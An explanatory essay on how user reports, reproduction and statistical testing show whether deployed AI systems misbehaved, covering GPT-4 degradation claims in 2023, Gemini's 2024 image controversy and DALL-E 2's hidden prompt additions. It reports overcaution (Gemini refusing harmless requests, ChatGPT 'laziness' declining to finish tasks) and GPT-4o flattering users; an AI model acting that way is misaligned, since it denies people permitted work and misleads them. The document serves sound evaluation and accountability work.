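# How user reports established that deployed AI models had misbehaved

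## What a user report can and cannot prove

A user report is a complaint, screenshot, log or described example from someone using a released AI system. Developers test their models before release, but millions of people ask them things that no tester thought of, and developers learn of some faults only when users post the responses. Between 2023 and 2026, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude all published examples of behaviour that the companies later confirmed, explained or reversed. An acknowledgement is a developer's public statement that the behaviour was real and unwanted. Some developers also carried out a rollback, replacing the released version with the earlier one, or published a postmortem explaining what failed, why they missed it and what would change.

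A user report may support three separate claims, which people tend to confuse: that the system produced the output, that it does so often, and that a particular thing caused it. A genuine, complete record of one conversation establishes that the output occurred and very little else. Showing that the behaviour is common requires the base rate, meaning how often it appears among all relevant responses, and normally only the developer has the logs to work that out. Showing the cause requires comparing the system with and without the suspected part, for example by deleting one line of its instructions and running the same prompts again (an ablation). A developer's claim to have found the root cause, meaning the specific change or training incentive behind the behaviour, needs the same kind of evidence.

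Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a bad output is an isolated problem or a sign of a systemic one. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the policy research organisation GovAI, Chan lists this among the gaps in the public evidence about AI models.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A different pick early in the reply changes what follows, so two people who type the same question into an unchanged model can get different answers.

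Many systems have a setting called temperature that controls this randomness. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the replies ought to be identical, but in practice they are not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the differences to rounding combined with changes in batch size. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit, but multiplying a row of numbers alone gave a different result from multiplying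 it alongside 2,047 others. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which users cannot see.

All this variation happens even when nobody changes anything. Developers can also change the behaviour in at least four places.

Training can change a model's behavior in ways its developers did not anticipate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It trains a base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer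 is correct, safe and liked by users. Adding a signal, or giving one more weight, can alter how the model replies to prompts that nobody considered when making the change.

An operator can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's conversation. This needs no training and can take effect at once. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make it more conversational, but did not change the model's name.

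The harness, meaning the software that manages the model's prompts, memory, tools and settings, can have the same effect. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem under two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake it also cut the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought, and did not restore it until 4 February. Anyone who complained in between that Extended was thinking less was right, though they could not have told this from the model's name. The harness can also switch users to a different model. Paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback.

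The last possible source of a fault is the serving infrastructure, the machines and low-level software that run the model. Thinking Machines notes that a different chip or software version may return different numbers for the same calculation. A fault at this level can spoil replies even when the model and its instructions haven't changed.

These look much the same to the person reading the reply, so users can be right that something changed but have no way of knowing what.

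### What counts as misbehaviour

If a chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong, anyone can look it up. Many of the best-known reports concern flattery, tone or political slant, which a reader needs some standard to judge. The most detailed public example of such a standard is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), first issued in 2024 and revised several times since, which describes how the company intends its models to behave. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, starting with OpenAI's fixed rules, followed by its system-level instructions, those of developers who build products on the model, those of users, and a set of loose defaults. It also gives sample replies, marked as compliant or in violation.

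The difference between a compliant reply and a violation can be small. In a sample under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room, which does not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Both sample replies are warm about the poem, but the compliant one also suggests an improvement and mentions the pattern. The other is a violation because it leaves the pattern out, though a screenshot of it would look harmless to most people.

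A user report can also make compliant behavior look like misbehavior. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and it answers "No" and argues against it. OpenAI marks this reply compliant and adds that the user may not know about the instruction. If the user posted the exchange online, it would look like political bias.

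OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". That seems right, with two reservations drawn from the same text. The Spec covers only the model, not other parts of the product, such as memory and custom instructions, that also shape what users see. It is also partly aspirational, because OpenAI usually aims it up to three months ahead of its current models and concedes that its released models do not yet fully match it. A single documented violation therefore does not contradict the company's claims, though a steady pattern of violations might.

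OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an offline evaluation, a fixed test run outside live use. It has 596 prompts covering 225 specific clauses of the Spec, each with a short note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. Compliance ran from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by how often real users send similar ones. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't mean that 28% of what it told people broke the rules. The prompts are also short, simple and few for the breadth of the document, and the grader is OpenAI's own model, although people checked its verdicts against responses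 they had labelled by hand.

Chan points out that a flat ban, such as never generating a certain kind of content, is easier to assess than a balance between two principles. When he wrote, he counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published documents setting out such rules. Users of other companies' systems have to appeal to common decency or to what the company has said elsewhere, and the developer's acknowledgement is often the first clear statement that the behaviour was unwanted.

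### What a hundred screenshots show

Suppose that a chatbot produces a billion responses a day, and that a hundred screenshots of the same fault appear in one day. The number of screenshots is the number of responses, times the fault rate, times the share of faulty responses that somebody posts. Nobody outside the company knows the fault rate or the share posted, so outsiders can't tell from the screenshots how common the fault is. A rare fault that users often post could produce the same hundred screenshots as a common fault that they seldom post.

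| Fault rate over all responses | Bad responses a day | Share posted that yields 100 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The number of screenshots users post is not enough to tell whether a fault is rare or common. A rare, shocking output that one in ten affected users posts can lead to as many screenshots as a common, dull one that hardly anyone posts.

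Reproduction, which means getting the behaviour again by independently running the same or a similar prompt, is far stronger evidence. For example, a prompt might trigger the fault either 10% of the time or one time in a million. If someone unconnected with the original report runs the prompt once and gets the fault, that result is 100,000 times more likely under the 10% rate. A reader who had thought the one-in-a-million rate a thousand times more likely than the 10% rate should now think the 10% rate a hundred times more likely.

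The calculation assumes one try. After a screenshot goes viral, thousands of people may run the prompt, and those who succeed post the result while the rest post nothing. If 10,000 people try, a one-in-a-million fault has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once, so a published success favours the 10% rate by only about 100 to 1. That is still good evidence, but a thousand times weaker than a success on a single try. Whoever posts a reproduction should say how many attempts it took.

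Failing to reproduce a reported fault does not rule it out. If the fault rate on a prompt is *p*, the chance of ten clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten clean re-runs give a 95% upper bound of roughly 26% on the rate. A fault that occurs one time in ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten re-runs. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and the developer may have fixed the fault in the meantime.

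Reproducing a fault gives an estimate of its rate on one prompt. The rate over all traffic also depends on how many people send that prompt or something close to it. Suppose a model gives a billion responses a day, and 10% of responses to the prompt have the fault. If a hundred people a day send it, there are ten bad responses, or one in 100 million. If five million people a day send something like it, there are 500,000, or one in 2,000. Rerunning the prompt would show about 10% in both cases. Trying many varied prompts shows how far the fault spreads, but calculating the overall rate still requires traffic figures.

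Google responded publicly in May 2024, after its search engine's new AI-written summaries had told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Its reply, *AI Overviews*, states that practically no one had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. The summary may well have failed nearly every time on that query and still have harmed almost nobody. Google also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which a summary appeared. That figure counts harmful or obscene content, so it may leave out summaries that were merely false. It also counts a query only once, even if a million people typed it. Google did the counting itself and did not publish its method.

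### Selection, fakes and missing context

People share AI replies that are funny, frightening or outrageous, and rarely post ordinary ones. Some also try to provoke errors. Google, for example, saw nonsensical new searches that appeared designed to produce them. Public databases of AI incidents are selective too. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they hold only what someone reported publicly or chose to submit, and two of the main ones draw on news articles, so faults enter those two largely because they made the news.

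Screenshots that users choose to share overcount bizarre behaviour, but they probably undercount faults that users enjoy. Chan observes that some violations are hard to notice, since a user whom a chatbot has manipulated might not realise it. Flattery can also go unnoticed, because the person receiving it may simply think the answer is good.

Anyone with an image editor can forge a screenshot of a conversation. Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots" mixed in with the real errors, including supposed advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and said those summaries never appeared. Google had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no count, but its denial is more believable because it admitted the errors about rocks and glue in the same post. It urged readers who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This is good advice on the first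 day but becomes less useful later, because Google was by then restricting when summaries appear, and after a fix a true report fails the test just as a forged one does.

A real screenshot can also mislead by leaving out context. The user may have spent ten earlier messages asking the chatbot to play a villain, then cropped them out. Even an honest user may not see all the context. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of system or developer messages, that a developer can insert "assistant" messages the model never wrote, and that in very long chats the software drops part of the history without necessarily notifying anyone. Asking the chatbot about its instructions doesn't help much, because its answer may also be unreliable. The Spec permits a model to deny having seen instructions that OpenAI or a developer has explicitly marked confidential.

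### What a checkable report contains

Companies do have channels for reports, but few people know them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that even many researchers who look for flaws were unaware of the options. The forms varied from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on that of the security organisation MITRE. Most asked only for the name of the model, or left the rest to an open text box. Put together with the arithmetic and the pitfalls described so far, their findings suggest what a report needs if a stranger is to check it:

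- The model, its exact version, the access channel and the user's location. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these four to fix a fault. "Claude", for instance, may mean any of several versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Location matters because of local laws.
- The date and time, since a system prompt or a setting can change overnight under the same model name.
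- The whole conversation from the first message, with any custom instructions, stored memories and attached files, and as text or a log where possible. If the system acts through tools, their configuration belongs here as well. The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks for the system's level of autonomy and its links to outside tools.
- Steps for getting the behaviour again, with the number of attempts and the number that failed.
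- What was wrong with the output and whom it affected, with the rule it broke if the developer has published one.
- Any theory about the cause, labelled as a theory. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* has a field for "suspected contributing factors", and the word "suspected" is the right one for nearly everything a user can offer on this point.

A post on social media rarely has half of this. Part of the reason, according to the survey's interviews, is that people who file reports wanted a short, simple form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system meant to serve both groups. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, shows only the questions that apply, and can send a single report to several developers and databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it as a demonstration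 on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

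## Complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March 2023, and by June some users were convinced that it was getting worse. The complaints continued through the summer and returned in a different form in December. Many people reported much the same thing, but hardly any had kept a record of the model's earlier behavior, and their reports never established whether it had declined.

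### The complaints and OpenAI's denial

On 3 June a user of OpenAI's developer forum called the current GPT-4 "disappointing" and compared it to a Ferrari that had turned into an old pickup. On 14 June another described "a steady degradation" over the previous week or so, with outright errors and less creativity. Futurism's *Touching Grass* quoted both posts. According to VentureBeat, people had been making similar complaints on Reddit for several months, and forum members guessed that OpenAI had altered the training data, the learning algorithm or the infrastructure. On 12 July Business Insider reported that GPT-4 had become "lazier and dumber" because of a "radical redesign".

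Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, replied on Twitter the next day, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He wrote that each new version was smarter than the last. His current hypothesis was that as people use the model more heavily, they start to notice flaws they had missed. He asked anyone with an example of a decline to post it. The Decoder noted one example in which GPT-4 gave the right answer only on the second attempt, which Welinder attributed to a bug.

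Welinder's request was fair but hard to meet. To show a decline, a user would need several answers to the same prompt from the spring and several more from July. Familiarity may well make people notice more flaws, as Welinder suggested, but his tweet contained no data to support this. Familiarity also cannot explain every such complaint, since Anthropic later confirmed similar ones about Claude.

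DailyAI reported that OpenAI soon followed the tweet with a short, more qualified blog post about gpt-4-0613, the version it had introduced in June. OpenAI said that most metrics had improved but some had dipped, and that it would let developers who use its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) choose a specific version. Users were therefore right that the model had changed, but they had not shown that it was worse overall, or that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, as a popular rumour claimed. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted the decline, thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

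### What Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured

Users had no record of the old model, but OpenAI kept dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023 available through its API, so anyone could put the same question to both versions of a model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this systematically in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, using the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low.

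The result that made headlines came from asking the models whether numbers such as 17077 are prime. In the first version of the paper, released in July, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering…*, misread the test as asking about 17077 repeatedly, when the researchers had asked about 500 different numbers.

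The first version had four tasks. The final one has eight, and its prime-number figures are much less dramatic because the researchers added 500 composite numbers (whole numbers that have other divisors) to the original 500 primes. These are its main results for GPT-4:

| Test | What the score counts | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
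| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems | Output that runs as given and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programming problems, extra text removed | Code that passes the tests | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Multi-step questions using Wikipedia | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
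| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The fall from 21% to 5% in direct answers to sensitive questions was arguably an improvement, because a model ought not to answer those questions directly. The large gain on the Wikipedia questions was partly due to formatting. The surrounding software expected replies in a set format, and the March model could find the right answer but lay it out wrongly. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

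Randomness alone doesn't explain changes of this size. On the opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed with each other on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June versions disagreed on 27%.

GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working in both mathematical tests. The prompt told it to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that often improves accuracy. On the prime-number test, the March version did so and averaged about 638 characters per answer, while the June version mostly answered just yes or no and averaged about four.

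The study could not confirm the complaints. It compared two snapshots in the API, but many of the people complaining used ChatGPT. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI regularly adjusted how the model worked there. At least one of the quoted complaints was made ten days before 13 June, the date in the newer snapshot's name. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say, in general, whether either model was getting better or worse.

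### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known criticism of the paper in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which readers were already discussing on 19 July. They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months and which developers never repeat for the largest models. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model uses those capabilities, and developers do it regularly. Behaviour should therefore shift over time while capabilities stay much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that everything in the paper fitted this pattern.

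The first version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but every number in the test was prime. A model would have scored 100% by always guessing "prime" and zero by always guessing "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence came from running the same test on 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite. The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was largely a switch from one default guess to the other.

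Chen and colleagues' final version supports this for June, when GPT-4 answered "composite" about 99% of the time. For March the two tests seem to disagree, since a model that called every number prime would have scored only 50% on the balanced set, not 84%. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the gap. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only those numbers composite would get all the primes and two-thirds of the random composites right, and score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.

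This match does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers and judged it mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Responding to similar transcripts, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the model often listed the divisors it should try and then, without trying any, stated that none worked. Either way, a last-digit rule can score 84% on this test, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can check for primes or has lost that ability.

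The test on happy numbers, which the researchers added later, is harder to pass by guessing. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so its unaided ability had not fallen. With the instruction, it scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The score fell because the June version no longer wrote out the steps when told to. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it also means that a user who had relied on that instruction for months was getting worse answers.

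The programming test raised the same issue. It used 50 recent "easy" problems from the practice site LeetCode, and the first version of the paper counted only whether the output would run as given. The prompt asked for only code, but the June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. A reader who removed the marks found that 35 of the 50 June answers passed, against 26 in March, according to *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The final version of the paper gives the same figures as percentages, 70% and 52%. The code itself had, if anything, improved on this test, though nine extra passes out of 50 is not strong evidence of that. The researchers still counted the formatting as a fault, which was reasonable because it broke an explicit instruction and would break any program that ran the output automatically.

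Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the difference between behaviour and capability is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user" whose prompts have stopped working. They denied only that the paper showed a loss of capability or deliberate weakening by OpenAI. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting deliberate weakening. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) used the episode to illustrate how hard it is to know whether a test measures the model or the wording of the prompt.

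### "Laziness" and the winter-break hypothesis

In late November 2023, users began to report that ChatGPT was refusing to complete tasks. OpenAI responded differently than it had in July, accepting that something was wrong without naming a cause. In a post on X, quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, it wrote that "This certainly isn't intentional" and that "model behavior can be unpredictable", and said it was looking into a fix. Zou told CFO Dive that the laziness was comparable to the unintended changes he and his colleagues had found that summer.

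Some users suggested their own explanation, that the model might be doing less work because it had learned from its training data that people work less in December, and its system prompt included the date. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this through the API on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. He gave it the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt dated May and 477 times with one dated December. Willison recorded that the average reply length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test put the probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large at less than one in four million.

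DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's replies don't follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. The t-test formally assumes one, but with nearly 500 replies in each group, the averages are usually close enough to normal for the test to work. His other objections are stronger. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reported that he could not reproduce the result and thought the difference was too small for users to notice.

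Lynch's figures imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread of reply lengths), so anyone repeating his test would need roughly 140 replies per month to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a real 5% drop in reply length would not explain the complaints that ChatGPT was refusing to finish people's work. The hypothesis remained unproven, and Lynch had tested only one task, using the API rather than ChatGPT.

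### How outsiders can test whether a model has changed

In both episodes users had no way to show that bad answers came from a change in the model rather than from chance. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test for this. The user sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted reference, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. If the model's weights are public, the reference can be a copy that the user runs. To test whether a service has changed over time, the user compares its current replies with replies saved earlier.

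The test then measures how alike the replies are. For any two replies to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of reference replies, over pairs of service replies, and over mixed pairs with one of each, and combines the averages as follows:

difference = (reference pairs) + (service pairs) − 2 × (mixed pairs)

Suppose that two old replies match at 12 positions on average, two new replies at 14, and an old and a new one at 10. The maximum mean discrepancy is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a 6, the user can pool the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups, recalculate, and repeat this many times. If the real figure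 is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the user concludes that the two sources differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The method doesn't need a list of correct answers, so it also works on essays and conversation. Because it compares whole sets of replies, ordinary variation between runs does not trigger it. In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and compared the original models with altered copies. Some copies stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which providers do to cut costs, and others added a hidden watermark to the text. With ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught an alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%), but it was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. It could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on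 computer code and tested on encyclopaedia text.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies claimed that each endpoint served one of four versions of Llama, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven of the 31 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one differed from the true Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any changes that would alter the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues declared this interest and stated that the company had no advance knowledge of the work.

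To run this test on ChatGPT in June 2023, a user would have needed replies saved from the spring. Even then, the test could have shown only that the model had changed, not that it had become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of the difference and the change in accuracy on programming problems. Regular testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of one, someone who tests an unchanged model every day for a month has an almost 80% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold reduces that chance.

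*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It tested eight model configurations from three such services on mathematics and science questions and on harmful requests, and separately used fingerprinting to identify the model behind each service. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the test on the mathematics and science questions, which agreed with the fingerprints. The paper cautions that passing does not prove that a service is genuine, because the test covers only the prompts sent.

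## Gemini's historically inaccurate images, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, users had discovered that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War, and on 22 February Google stopped it from drawing people. The mistake was visible in the pictures themselves, so users didn't need a record of earlier behaviour, as people who complained about GPT-4 in 2023 did. They had much more trouble showing why Gemini drew such pictures and whether Google had intended it to.

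### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot a few days before renaming it Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). A separate Google model, Imagen 2, generated the images.

The first complaints to spread were about Gemini's pictures of present-day people. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, a report for The Verge, Robertson quotes a former Google employee who wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". He had asked for pictures of a Swedish woman and an American woman, among others, and the results appeared to show mostly or only people of colour. In *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation*, Schoon traces the controversy to a post with pictures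 of Australian, American, British and German women, all with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product at Google, pointed out that such pictures were not incorrect.

Users then began posting Gemini's historical images. On 20 February John Lussier posted its German soldiers on X and wrote "This is not good". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) later reprinted the post in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, for Fortune. The most widely shared examples came from the account @EndofWokeness. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reported that in these posts, a request for a portrait of a Founding Father of America produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. "An image of a pope" produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Elon Musk, who owns X and the rival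 AI company xAI, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson shared such posts with their followers. The New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page on 22 February.

On 21 February, Google admitted on X to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but called the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures "generally a good thing". Krawczyk added that Google would keep showing a wide range of people for open-ended requests and adjust the tool for historical ones. The next morning, Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people and promised an improved version soon.

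On 23 February, Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the closest thing to a postmortem that the company offered. He apologised, called some of the images "inaccurate or even offensive", and named two causes.

### The two causes that Google gave

The first cause was Google's attempt to correct a real problem. Image generators learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, and they tend to reproduce whatever the web most often associates with a word. When The Washington Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, for pictures of a person receiving social services, the model drew only non-white people, although 63% of Americans on food stamps were white. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players would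 not get players of only one ethnicity.

This tuning should affect only some requests. "Someone walking a dog" leaves the person's race and sex open. A user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's own examples, has specified the race. "A German soldier from 1943" is harder because the user names no race, but the date and the army largely determine it. A rule that checked only for words such as "white" or "woman" would vary the soldier's race and sex just as it would the dog walker's. Raghavan did not describe the rule that Google used. He wrote only that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

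The second cause he gave was that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it mistook them for sensitive ones. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* gives an example from before the pause. The outlet's reporters asked Gemini several times for a picture of a white person, and each time it declined, saying that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes".

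The first cause adds people of other races to pictures where they don't belong, and the second makes Gemini refuse to produce a picture. Together they could account for nearly everything users posted, but if Gemini had simply become too cautious about race, it should have refused requests for every race. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports that Gemini supplied images celebrating the achievements of Native Americans and Asians, and that white people appeared to be the only group it refused to show. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse any particular group, but he did not explain why it refused that one. He also did not explain what "over time" meant, given that the feature was three weeks old.

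Some refusals on 21 February, the day Google promised to fix the problem immediately, may also have happened simply because Google was blocking prompts in a hurry, and not because of the original fault. Robertson found that day that Gemini on a desktop computer would not draw German soldiers or "an American president from the 1800s". It refused to draw Vikings for another reporter but drew them for her.

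### Did Gemini rewrite people's requests?

Many people believed the tuning worked by having Gemini add words such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to the user's request before passing it to the image model, without telling the user. Ars Technica wrote in *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) that Gemini "seems to do something similar" to an earlier OpenAI system. Some of its evidence was weak, since it came from someone on X who claimed to have talked Gemini into describing the process.

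Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team and was then at the AI company Hugging Face, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations for the images. Google might be adding words to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might be generating more images than it needed, say ten, ranking them by skin tone and showing the top four. Most users could not have told from the images which method was being used.

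The images of German soldiers fit the first mechanism better than ranking, because ranking can only choose among pictures the model has already generated. A model trained on photographs of the German army would seldom generate an Asian woman in its uniform unless something in the request prompted it to. This is only an argument from plausibility, though, and a third possibility is that Google had trained the image model itself to vary the people it generated.

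Raghavan's word "tuning" covers all of these, and his post does not mention rewritten prompts. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* fairly called it a "partial explanation". Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated the rewriting as a fact, and advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss, in Platformer's words, "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". The rewriting was probably real, but Google's public explanation that week confirmed only the aim of the tuning and its failure.

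### How users caught DALL-E 2 adding words

People suspected hidden words so quickly because users had caught OpenAI adding them in 2022. On 18 July that year, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced "a new technique" for its image generator. The technique acted "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what the technique was.

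Users found that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts by giving it unfinished sentences. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). When he asked for pixel art of a person holding such a sign, the sign read "FEMALE", and a third variation produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, credit the writer Andy Baio with a similar test on the day of the announcement, using the prompt "a sign that spells". His signs had words such as "Africa", "Asian" and "woman" on them.

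The trick works because the hidden words go at the end of the prompt. If software adds "black" to "a person holding a sign that says", the model paints "black" on the sign. With an ordinary request, the same addition changes only the person's appearance, which nobody can distinguish from chance. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that image models rarely produce readable text unless it is in the prompt. Several signs carrying words for race or sex are therefore very hard to explain any other way. Because the words did not appear every time, Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding them to only some prompts.

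An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. OpenAI still would not give the magazine access to run its own tests. By October 2023 the company was describing the practice openly. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* has an entry for "Prompt Transformations", in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's text before the image model receives it.

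In the 2022 case, unlike the Gemini case, users demonstrated the mechanism from outside and the developer agreed that they had it right. A sign test on Gemini would have needed pictures of people, so users could no longer run one after Google's pause.

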